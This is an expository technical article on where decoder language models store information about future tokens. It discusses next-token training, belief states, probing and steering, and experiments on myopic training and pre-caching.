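# Next-token training, deferred planning, and where language models store information about what comes later

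## Where a decoder can keep information about what comes next

A decoder language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. These models learn mainly by predicting the next token of existing text. Researchers disagree about how much a model trained this way works out early about later text, such as the end of a sentence or the answer to a problem. They also disagree about where the model stores this information and whether a different training task would change how much it works out early or where it stores the result.

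In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". This example is small enough to examine where the model held information about "rabbit" when it wrote "His".

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could write this couplet. It could improvise, producing one token after another and selecting a rhyme only at the last position. Or it could plan, selecting the rhyme word in advance and fitting the other tokens to it, which requires an internal representation of "rabbit" that is active early and influences the words in between. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of planning in Haiku, though other models seem to differ. Judging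 such findings requires knowing where a decoder could represent a word before producing it.

### How a decoder computes and learns

The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is a hidden state, written $h_{\ell,t}$. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models that *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tests on couplets, has vectors of 8,192 numbers and 80 layers, so 20 tokens of verse produce 1,600 hidden states.

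Each layer adds the outputs of two modules to the vector it receives. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, transforms the information within one position. Because layers add their results to a running sum, information can persist from one layer to the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes this sum as a shared communication channel. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into next-token probabilities.

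For attention, the model computes three further vectors at each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at positions up to $t$, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and averages the values with those weights:

$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{t,s}\,v_s,\qquad a_{t,s}=\operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

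Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The condition $s\le t$ makes the attention causal, meaning that no position draws on a later one. The hidden states of earlier positions therefore stay the same when new tokens arrive, so the model can compute their keys and values once and store them in an attention cache. At each generation step, the model computes vectors for only the newest token, attends to the cache, and appends one key and value per attention head in every layer.

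*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the cache as the system's internal state, in the engineering sense, and calls it a "minimal sufficient statistic" of the past. The cache does seem sufficient, since the model needs only the cache and the newest token to compute the next step. But it doesn't seem minimal, because it grows with every token, whether or not that token will matter again.

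The layout also limits which layers can use a result at later positions. Attention in each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a result that first appears in layer 60 at the newline is available to later positions only from layer 61 upward. The final hidden state has no layer above it, so no later position can attend to it. It affects later positions only through the token sampled from the probabilities it produces. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating the cache as the memory that carries forward and the final-layer vector as a summary of the current step. In a standard decoder, then, later positions would lose nothing if the final hidden state held only information about the next token. The sampled token re-enters at the bottom layer and passes through the whole stack.

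Training sets the weights, the numbers in all these matrices. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, give the usual starting point: the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that product,

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing, and together with causal attention it lets a single pass score every position. If the couplet were a training text, the model would predict "rabbit" with "His hunger was like a starving" already in place, and the loss at the newline would depend only on the probability of "His". The model can have a low loss there without having found a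 rhyme. The loss for "rabbit" can still change the newline's hidden states during training, because later positions attend to them.

### Places for a word that is not yet written

Suppose the model has processed the newline after "grab it" but has not started the second line. Information about that line's last word could be in one or more of these places.

- The hidden states at the newline may carry it. Some layer there might represent "rabbit", or only the sound that the line has to end on.
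- The cached states of earlier positions may carry it. The states over "grab it" reflect how the phrase sounds, and every later position can attend to them directly, so nothing obliges the model to copy the sound to the newline. Most of the models that Ma and Rui tested keep relying on the first line's last word in this way.
- The text may carry it. At the newline that means the first line only, but by the time the model has written "like a starving", the words on the page have narrowed the choice to something that can be hungry. A model that reasons in writing can put an entire plan there.
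- The weights hold what is common to all poems, for instance that "rabbit" and "habit" sound like "grab it" and that rabbits eat carrots. They hold the ending of this particular poem only if the model memorised it in training.
- Or the word is nowhere yet, because the model will work it out at the end of the line.

Whether a newline has its own token depends on the model. Ma and Rui point out that the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models treat a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma-3 splits them in two.

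### Contained information and completed computation

The last possibility on the list looks paradoxical. Lindsey and colleagues took the most likely token at each step, so the prompt and the weights determined the whole second line before its first word appeared. In that sense "rabbit" was there from the start, but the model may not have computed it until the final step.

A list of roads shows the difference. Suppose A to B is 2 km, A to C is 4 km, B to D is 9 km and C to D is 5 km. These distances determine the shortest route from A to D, which is 9 km through C, compared with 11 km through B. But the route itself isn't in the list. Someone has to work it out by adding and comparing distances, and doing so doesn't change the list.

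Shannon's information theory, the standard mathematical account of information, does not capture this difference. Mutual information, its measure of how much $X$ reveals about $Y$, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and by the data processing inequality no processing of $X$ can increase it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, object to this using the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages reveal as much about the enemy's plans before decryption as after it by Shannon's measure, but people who have to act on them can use them only after decryption.

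Their remedy is to name the observer. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that an observer can use, and let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$ be the lowest average surprise (the expected negative log-probability of the true $Y$) that any predictor in the set achieves when it has $X$. The usable information is the improvement over having no $X$ at all:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

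This is Shannon's measure if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, but when $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, computation can create usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to what a model can learn from data. One of its cases is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games, without human examples. The rules are short and training added no outside facts about the game, so classical theory implies that the trained network contains almost no information. Finzi and colleagues reject this conclusion as clearly wrong.

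Deferral means leaving a multi-step computation undone at one position and doing it at later positions, when its result is needed. It is mostly a claim about computation rather than information. A model that improvises its rhyme still has the information it needs at the newline, since "grab it" is in the cache and the rules of rhyme are in the weights, but it puts off the search for a rhyming word. So evidence that a model's states contain everything that determines the answer does not count against deferral, and failure to find the answer in one hidden state does not show that the model lacks the information to produce it.

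The two differ by degree. A model may have computed the required sound but no word, or it may represent "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates without having selected one. Some tasks also require an immediate choice. A driver at A must turn towards B or C at once, and the right turn depends on the sum, whereas a line that opens with "His" can still end in many ways.

### Reading and changing hidden states

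A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from the hidden states of a frozen language model. It is usually linear, $\hat{y}=\operatorname{softmax}(Wh+b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $W$ and $b$ are learned. Ma and Rui had their models complete 1,000 couplets and fitted probes at different layers and positions to predict the rhyme word that each model went on to write. They then tested the probes on 200 more couplets.

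A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the known faults of probes, including that a probe may simply memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang propose correcting for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting the accuracy it reaches there. A deeper problem is that a probe shows whether information is available in a hidden state, but not whether the language model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this limit well established.

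Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Belinkov reports an argument for using the most complex probe, because it gives the best estimate of the information present. Others prefer simple probes, because a complex one may do the computation itself. Barez and colleagues express this worry by distinguishing between what is "computable from" a state and what the state encodes. A strong enough probe, trained on hidden states that hold the four roads, could learn to add and compare, and would then output the shortest route even if the language model had never computed it. A powerful probe seems right for testing whether the state contains the information, while a linear probe comes nearer to testing whether the model has done the computation. Even a linear probe's success is only suggestive, and its failure may mean that the model stores the result in a form a linear map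 cannot read.

Newer tools turn hidden states into English explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool and warns that its explanations sometimes contain made-up details.

Steering tests whether a model uses information in its hidden state by changing that state and observing the output. The experimenter picks a direction $v$, often the average difference between hidden states in two kinds of text, and replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added the difference between the states for "Love" and "Hate" while a model continued "I hate you because". The steered model declared affection, while the unsteered model had produced an insult. The direction can also come from a probe. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues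 (2026) used the difference between the probe weights for two rhyme sounds. When they added it at the newline after a line ending in "brick", the model Gemma2 9B ended the next line with "core" instead of "trick".

Activation patching, a closely related method, replaces the hidden state with one from another run. Ma and Rui, for instance, took states from a run whose first line ended in "fear", patched them into one whose first line ended in "fright", and checked which word the second line rhymed with.

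A change in the output is evidence that the altered state can influence what the model writes, but weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may shift several features at once or work through a pathway largely unrelated to the supposed mechanism. Ma and Rui leave open whether the rhyme information they patched in at the newline plays a part in normal generation. Null results are also ambiguous, because erasing information from one state may leave the output unchanged if another state holds a copy.

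### Training objectives

Wyatt and colleagues survey alternatives to next-token prediction, some of which, such as diffusion models, give up left-to-right writing. The comparisons most relevant to deferral involve four objectives. Next-token prediction trains a model to give high probability to each token given all the tokens before it. Multi-token prediction trains it to predict several future tokens from the same position, typically through separate output modules that share one hidden state. Next-latent prediction trains a model so that its next hidden state can be predicted from its current one and the next token. Embedding prediction, whose main family is called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), trains a model to predict a vector that represents missing or future content rather than the content itself.

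## The argument that next-token training allows planning to be deferred

At the newline in the couplet about the carrot, the model's loss depends only on the probability it gives to "His". The argument for deferral extends this observation to all text:

1. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a text into next-token terms, so a model that gets every term right has the whole text right.
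2. The loss at a position reaches its minimum once the final hidden state there yields the correct distribution for the next token.
3. Attention lets later positions look up earlier ones, so they can fetch whatever that final hidden state lacks.
4. Therefore no single hidden state has to summarise the past for the whole future, and work that only later tokens need can wait until the model reaches them.

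Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves a precise version of the claim about the minimum. Let $\pi_t$ be the true distribution of the next token given all the text so far, and suppose a summary $T_t$ of that text determines it, so that $\pi_t=h(T_t)$ for some function $h$. A model that keeps only $T_t$ can then reach the lowest possible loss at that position. A wider hidden state cannot lower the loss further, because once $T_t$ is known, the rest of the text does not change $\pi_t$. Hong adds that such a summary suffices for the next token but not for the whole future.

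### Belief states

A summary that does suffice for the whole future is a belief state. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, define it for a text $x_{1:T}$ of which the model has read the first $t$ tokens. A vector $v_t$ is a belief state if some randomised function $g$, with $v_t$ as its only input, can sample the rest of the text with the correct probabilities:

$$g(v_t)\sim P(x_{t+1:T}\mid x_{1:t})$$

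Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) put the same condition in statistical terms in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. A belief state is a sufficient statistic of the past, which means that adding the original text to it would not improve any prediction about the future. They trace the idea to control theory and reinforcement learning, where an agent may have to act on a summary of a long history.

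The text so far is trivially a belief state for itself, and so is a decoder's whole attention cache, but the argument for deferral is about single vectors. Hu and colleagues prove that a next-token predictor can be perfect even though the vector entering its output layer is not a belief state. They describe this as a well-known fact that they are only formalising.

Hu and colleagues' proof is a counterexample with two equally likely texts, ACA and BCB. No predictor can avoid one bit of loss on the first letter, but that letter determines the other two. Hu and colleagues construct an encoder that achieves this minimum loss while giving the prefixes A and B the same vector, $(-1,1)$, from which the output layer predicts C. Because the vector is the same for both prefixes, it contains no information about whether the text will end in A or B. The encoder then gives AC and BC different vectors,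 so the output layer predicts the last letter correctly. The encoder can distinguish these prefixes because it reads the first letter again, as a transformer can through attention.

### Copying eight bits

A longer text shows how much a final hidden state may leave out. Suppose that every training text consists of eight random bits, a separator, a fixed filler token, and then the same eight bits again. The lowest possible total loss is eight bits, one for each random bit when it first appears. The other ten tokens are predictable and add no loss.

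At the separator, the next token is always the filler, so an optimal final hidden state can be the same vector for all 256 possible prompts and hold none of the eight bits. A belief state at the separator must hold all eight, because the 256 prompts have 256 different continuations. Without the filler, the separator's final state would need to hold the first bit but could still omit the other seven.

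A single attention head can do the copying by always reading the token nine positions back, which supplies each bit just when the model has to predict it. At the filler, the tenth token, the model has to predict the first bit, which is nine positions back. Once it has written that bit, it has to predict the second, which is also nine positions back, and so on to the end.

| Last token processed | Next token | Bits of the prompt that an optimal final state needs | Bits that a belief state needs |
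|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth random bit | Fifth random bit | 0 | 4 |
| Separator | Filler | 0 | 8 |
| Filler | First copied bit | 1 | 8 |
| First copied bit | Second copied bit | 1 | 7 |
| Seventh copied bit | Eighth copied bit | 1 | 1 |

### Why recurrent networks have to carry everything

A recurrent network computes each state from the previous state and the newest token, $h_{t+1}=f(h_t,x_{t+1})$, with no cache to look things up in. In the example with ACA and BCB, if it gave A and B the same state, it would also give AC and BC the same state, which would add one bit to its loss on the last letter. So it has to keep the first letter while it predicts C, even though the letter doesn't help with that prediction.

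*Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* (Shalizi and Shalizi, 2004) states the general result. If a summary of the past is sufficient to predict the next token, and the old summary and the new token together determine the new summary, then the summary is sufficient to predict the whole future. The summary gives the distribution of the next token. Once that token is known, the update rule gives the next summary, which gives the distribution of the token after it, and so on. To recover this property, Teoh and colleagues train transformers to predict their own next hidden state.

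In the copying task, a perfect recurrent network therefore needs at least 256 distinct states at the separator, and each additional bit in the prompt doubles that number. Transformers avoid this requirement. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, whereas a model that must carry the string in a fixed-size state can copy only what that state can hold. Deferral makes the task feasible here, although it can look like a weakness when one wants compact summaries.

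A loss on single tokens can also teach long-range structure. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) considers tests that try to distinguish a recurrent network's output from real text by examining $k$ consecutive tokens and the text before them. It shows that anyone with a successful test could use it to adjust the network's predictions and lower its next-token loss. So if a slightly larger network would not achieve a noticeably lower loss, no test up to a given complexity can succeed. The required network size grows polynomially with $k$ and does not depend on the length of the document. However, the theorem's bound on running time grows faster than exponentially with $k$, and the proof assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss.

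### What the chain rule leaves out

The chain rule holds for every distribution, but it gives no information about how hard each next token is to compute. Cao and Vempala note that learning to predict next tokens is equivalent to learning to predict whole documents only if one ignores computation. A text made up of a number followed by its prime factors shows the difference. An ordinary program can easily produce one by picking the primes, multiplying them, writing the product and then writing the primes, which it has kept in memory.

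A decoder cannot use this method. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) analyse generators that can reread everything written so far at each step but can carry little or no private information from one step to the next. A standard decoder carries none, in their sense, because the text determines everything in its cache. Its only randomness comes from sampling tokens, so it can't choose random primes and keep them secret while it writes their product. It has to write the number first and factor it afterwards, and cryptographers generally assume that factoring large numbers of this kind is infeasible.

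The same information would be easy to write if the factors came first and the product last. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, also stress that left-to-right is only one of several possible factorisations of a text's probability. Arnon and colleagues show that a generator allowed to insert tokens anywhere can write the factors and then put their product in front of them.

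Deferring planning therefore loses no information, because the earlier text stays available, but it can leave a later position with more computation than the model can do. The loss at that position then stays above its minimum. The argument for deferral describes models at the minimum, so it no longer applies without modification.

### How long the work can wait

A model can defer planning only until the first token that depends on the plan. If the filler in the copying task were replaced by a token that records whether the prompt contains an odd or even number of ones, the separator's final state would have to contain a result computed from all eight bits.

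Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show how the future enters the correct next-token probabilities. They compare next-token models with energy-based models, which assign a score to a complete answer at once. A next-token model gives the same distribution over answers if its score $q$ for a token $y$ after the text $s$ has the form

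$$q(s,y)=r(s,y)+V(s\oplus y),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{j}\exp q(s,j)$$

Here $r$ scores the token itself, $s\oplus y$ is the text with the token added, and $V$ combines the scores of all possible continuations. $V$ drops out for the token that ends the answer. A correct next-token score therefore accounts for everything that might follow. Blondel and colleagues conclude that when next-token models fail to plan, the cause is the difficulty of minimizing the loss, not the objective itself. In experiments with tiny models, where they could calculate everything exactly, both kinds of model reached the same minimum. They concede that $V$ may be very hard to learn, because the model must estimate the value of all continuations from the preceding text alone.

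This result seems compatible with deferral. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, so $V$ cancels out if it is the same for every candidate token. The future matters at a position only to the extent that it favours one candidate over another. At the separator in the copying task there is only one candidate, so the eight bits make no difference to its probability.

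Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the equivalence in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They write the next-token probability as an average over whole responses and infer that a model should be aware of all these responses before it generates any token. But this identity holds however the model computes the probabilities, so it holds in the copying task even if the separator's final state is blank. In their own experiments, hidden states predicted nearby outputs much better than distant ones.

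The limited computation at each position also makes it useful for a model to start work early rather than defer it. As Noci and colleagues point out, a model produces every token with a single forward pass, whether the token is easy or hard. If the model deferred all the work for a hard token to the position just before it, the layers at that position would have to do it alone. Earlier positions can instead compute partial results, such as whether each pair of bits contains an odd number of ones, and store them in the cache for the later position to combine.

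Computation at earlier positions adds parallel work, though, and can't make a chain of dependent steps through the hidden states longer than the stack of layers. Only writing tokens and reading them back can extend that chain. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) gives a similar summary of the theory, in which autoregressive transformers have limited expressive power but enough written intermediate steps can extend it. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites an argument by Malach that much of the power of these models comes from such written steps rather than from their specific architecture. Deferring planning is therefore a greater disadvantage when the model must answer at once than when it has room to work things out in writing.

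### Allowing deferral and causing it

Hu and colleagues' theorem shows that an optimal predictor without belief states exists, but not that training finds it. Other optimal predictors keep all eight bits at the separator and have the same loss. Hong makes the same point with a hidden state that includes an extra block of numbers the output layer does not use. Changing that block does not change the next-token loss.

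In practice, the hidden state at the separator may rarely be blank. Information persists from layer to layer unless some layer cancels it. The model also applies the same weights at every position, so a head that gathers recent bits because they help with prediction elsewhere will probably gather them at the separator too. Errors on later tokens also shape earlier hidden states below the final layer, so training can reward computation that helps predict only later tokens.

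In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested what small transformers learn from next-token training. They trained the models on sequences from simple random processes for which they could calculate the ideal belief state after every prefix. One process repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next-token distribution.

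A linear map could recover these belief states from all the layers at one position together, but not well from any single layer, including the final one. The distances between the recovered states matched those between the true belief states closely ($R^2=0.95$) and those between next-token distributions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). So the transformer kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token, but not in its final hidden state. The final layer did represent belief states for another process, where next-token predictions already reflect the differences between belief states.

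The result fits the argument for deferral in the case of the final hidden state, but it also shows that a model that can defer does not necessarily do so. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The task therefore did not require a linear representation, but gradient descent produced one anyway. The processes they studied had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They expect that a model of natural language would have to compress its belief states, which would need more dimensions than the model's hidden states have.

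Next-token training sometimes leaves information about later tokens out of a model's hidden state. Hu and colleagues trained probes on the path-star task, a route-finding puzzle, and found that their own model's hidden state contained all the later tokens of the route, while a next-token model's contained them only incompletely.

### Why a belief state is not yet a plan

The copying task involves no calculation, so a state that holds the eight bits already holds the answer. In most tasks, a belief state can hold the information needed to work out the answer without holding the answer itself, because the definition puts no limit on the computation that $g$ may do. If the text about the four roads between A and D goes on to give the shortest route, a state that merely stores the four distances is a belief state, because $g$ can do the adding and comparing. The model itself may not have compared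 anything. Hu and colleagues similarly note that in their route-finding puzzle, storing the complete description of the graph is sufficient but not necessary for a belief state.

Requiring the smallest possible belief state excludes such cases in some tasks but not in others. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in *Computational Mechanics* that the smallest summary consistent with accurate prediction treats two pasts as the same whenever they lead to the same distribution over futures. If the eight bits and the filler were followed only by a token for odd or even, a belief state could still store all eight bits, but the smallest one would store only the odd-or-even result, which the model would have to compute. The requirement does not help when a number is followed by its prime factors. The number and its factors determine each other, so a state that stores either one is as small as possible,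 and a model that stores the number may not have begun to factor it.

A state can also hold a plan without being a belief state. If the newline state in the couplet encoded "rabbit" as the last word and little else, the model would have made the main decision about its second line, but the state would not contain enough information to sample the rest of that line with the right probabilities.

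## How errors on later tokens shape earlier hidden states

If the couplet about the carrot is in the training data, a poor prediction of "rabbit" can change what the model learns to compute at the newline. Next-token training can therefore teach the model to compute information at one position that is useful only for a later prediction. Researchers have tried to measure how much of this early computation ordinary training produces.

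### One loss, many positions

A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine instead that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$, with all copies equal. The loss $L_j$ at position $j$ then depends on the copies at positions 1 to $j$, since attention reaches back but never forward. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, becomes a double sum:

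$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}L_j$$

Each training step moves the weights slightly against this gradient. The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j>i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve a later prediction, so next-token training does not optimize each position only for its own prediction.

A text with 64 predictions has 64 terms from a position's own loss and 2,016 from losses at later positions, but these counts are a poor guide to the terms' strength. Wu and colleagues measured both parts in Pythia-410M, one of a family of open models with published training checkpoints. The part from each position's own loss was larger throughout training.

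No later position reads a token's final hidden state, so errors on later tokens never reach it. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) reports probe results consistent with this. In a 12-layer transformer, a probe for the previous token had a loss of 2.16 at layer 10 and 3.98 at layer 12. The model seems to keep context available through most of its layers and drop it at the end, where the state is used only to predict the next token.

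janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, had already argued that gradients flowing through attention make a model trade some accuracy on the next token for accuracy on later ones. The post also warns against a common misreading. Training gives the model no reason to choose tokens that make the rest of the text easier to predict, because the training text is fixed and the model's own choices do not affect it. The trade-off concerns hidden states only.

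Nor does all planning depend on later errors. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a model may have to work out the opponent's replies, and the loss on that one move already rewards the effort. (Whether training then succeeds is another matter, as its failure on path-star graphs shows.)

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a hidden state might help with later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes features for later positions to use, even though they do not help the current prediction. Breadcrumbs are features the model computes for the current prediction that also happen to help later ones. At the newline in the couplet, working out the rhyme sound would be pre-caching if it did not help predict "His". Recognising that the text is a poem would be a breadcrumb, since it helps predict both the next word and the rhyme.

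Finding information in a hidden state that is useful for later tokens doesn't show whether errors on those tokens trained the model to put it there. janus gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower", where models retrieve facts such as the tower's location as soon as they have read the name, even though the next word is almost certainly "is". This looks like pre-caching, but establishing that requires knowing whether the model would still retrieve the location if it had never been trained on later errors.

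Wu and colleagues therefore define a myopic model, one that never gives up accuracy on the present token for the sake of later ones. Its weights $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

Here the last argument of $L_i$ is the copy of the weights at position $i$, and the others are the copies at earlier positions. If the earlier hidden states stay as $\tilde\theta$ produces them, no other weights would predict the present token better on average. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model of the same architecture can reach. The breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts a small gap.

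A small gap shows only that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching. A particular model might still put much of its capacity into later tokens, losing about as much on present predictions as it gains on later ones. To check for this, Wu and colleagues use a second measure, the local myopia bonus. They freeze a trained model's past hidden states and estimate how much better a new set of weights could predict the present token if it were optimized only for that token.

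### Myopic training

To estimate the gap, Wu and colleagues train one model in the ordinary way and a second in which errors at later positions cannot change the hidden states of earlier positions.

1. The model processes the text as usual. Every position attends to all earlier ones.
2. At each layer, the program makes a copy of the hidden states and marks it as constant, so that no gradient passes through it.
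3. When position $j$ attends to an earlier position, it uses a key and a value computed from the constant copy. For its own key and value it uses the live hidden state.
4. The program computes the loss at every position and sends the errors back. The error at $j$ changes the computation at $j$, including the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values, but it stops at those earlier states.

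Training can therefore teach later positions to use whatever earlier states contain, but it never teaches earlier positions to store information for later ones. Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a myopic model under conditions that include strong convexity, which roughly means a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. The losses of real networks don't have that shape, so the theorem makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee its result for them.

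### Tasks that reward early work

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should matter. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the model only repeats its input. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the ten previous inputs. It can compute $\sin(10\,x_n)$ at every position in its first layer, though that position has no immediate use for the result. The second layer can then add up ten stored results. Otherwise the model has to read ten raw numbers and compute ten sines in a single layer, which is much harder for a small network.

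The models had two layers. The table gives their loss divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26 on this measure.

| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At $p=0.3$, the ordinary model solved the task almost perfectly, while the myopic one did little better than always answering zero. Perhaps more surprisingly, the ordinary model still learned to prepare each sine at $p=0.01$, when there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions needs it.

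Linear probes confirmed that, after the first layer, the hidden state at position $n$ contained $\sin(10\,x_n)$ but none of the earlier sines, which appeared only after the second layer. Because $x_n$ and $\sin(10\,x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation, the probes could not have calculated the sine from $x_n$, so the model must have already computed it.

Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a fixed length. The next token at a padding position is another zero, so any other computation done there serves later tokens. Compared with no extra padding, padding to ten digits raised the ordinary model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers to 99% and lowered the myopic model's from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic model could not use the extra positions for calculation and also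 found it harder to attend to the right digits in a longer text.

### Ordinary text

These tasks show that transformers learn to pre-cache when it helps, but the benefit may be small in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages, each cut to 64 tokens. As a baseline, they trained a model with no access to past states, which predicts each token using only the one before it.

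| Model | Cross-entropy (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| New weights reading the ordinary model's frozen past states | 3.26 |
| No access to past states | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12. Access to the past improved the ordinary model by 2.05 nats and the myopic one by 1.93, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit. The local myopia bonus was only 0.02, so preparing for later tokens reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on present tokens very little. The myopic model did better at the beginning of a text, where there are few earlier hidden states to draw on, and worse later on.

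The 94% is impressive, but the baseline is very weak. Even a myopic model's first layer can read the identity of every earlier token without any preparation, and knowing the recent words probably accounts for most of the next word's predictability. Pre-caching could contribute only to the rest. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for computation that becomes useful much later.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do, and that pre-caching becomes more important with scale. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes earlier informal runs with the same trend, in which four myopic models lost little accuracy at 117 million parameters and more as size increased to 1.5 billion. janus had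 no figures to share and warned against treating the runs as strong evidence.

Training the larger Pythia models from scratch would have required more data, so all runs in the comparison started from published checkpoints and continued on 10 million sequences, again of 64 tokens. The myopic runs therefore began with models that had already learned to pre-cache. They may have kept some of those features, which would make the measured gap too small, or lost them and had too little training to find a substitute, which would make it too large. The trend is suggestive, but the gaps are not reliable estimates of what models of each size would lose if they had never learned to pre-cache.

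### Circuit sharing

A feature can also appear at a position where it helps neither the current prediction nor any later one. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned at one position tends to run at others too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. The tower's location might be an example, if the model learned to look up a landmark's location in texts where the city comes next and then does so after every mention of a landmark.

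Rofin and colleagues separate the sources of the training signal for one hidden state at a time. Choose the hidden state at position $i$ and layer $k$, and compute each loss twice, once normally ($L_j$) and once with this hidden state held constant ($\bar L_j$). The difference between the two gradients is the signal that passes through the chosen state. The whole gradient then splits exactly:

$$\nabla L=\underbrace{\nabla L_i-\nabla\bar L_i}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j-\nabla\bar L_j\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j}\nabla\bar L_j}_{\text{shared}}$$

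The direct part improves the state's own next-token prediction, and the pre-cached part improves later predictions that use the state. The shared part is everything else. Its name is a little misleading because it includes the signal by which later errors shape the hidden states at all other positions, so some of what is shared for one state is pre-caching for another.

Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on two small tasks to see what the model loses without each source. Each text starts with ten random letters from a three-letter alphabet. The model then has to produce the most frequent letter in Majority, or the letter that most often came directly after an A in Conditioned Majority. For the string ACBBACBBAB, the answers are B and C, respectively.

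Majority only requires counting, but Conditioned Majority requires another step first. The first layer has to mark each letter with its predecessor before the second layer can count the letters that followed an A. The marks don't help predict the next letter of a random string, so the error on that letter doesn't train the model to make them.

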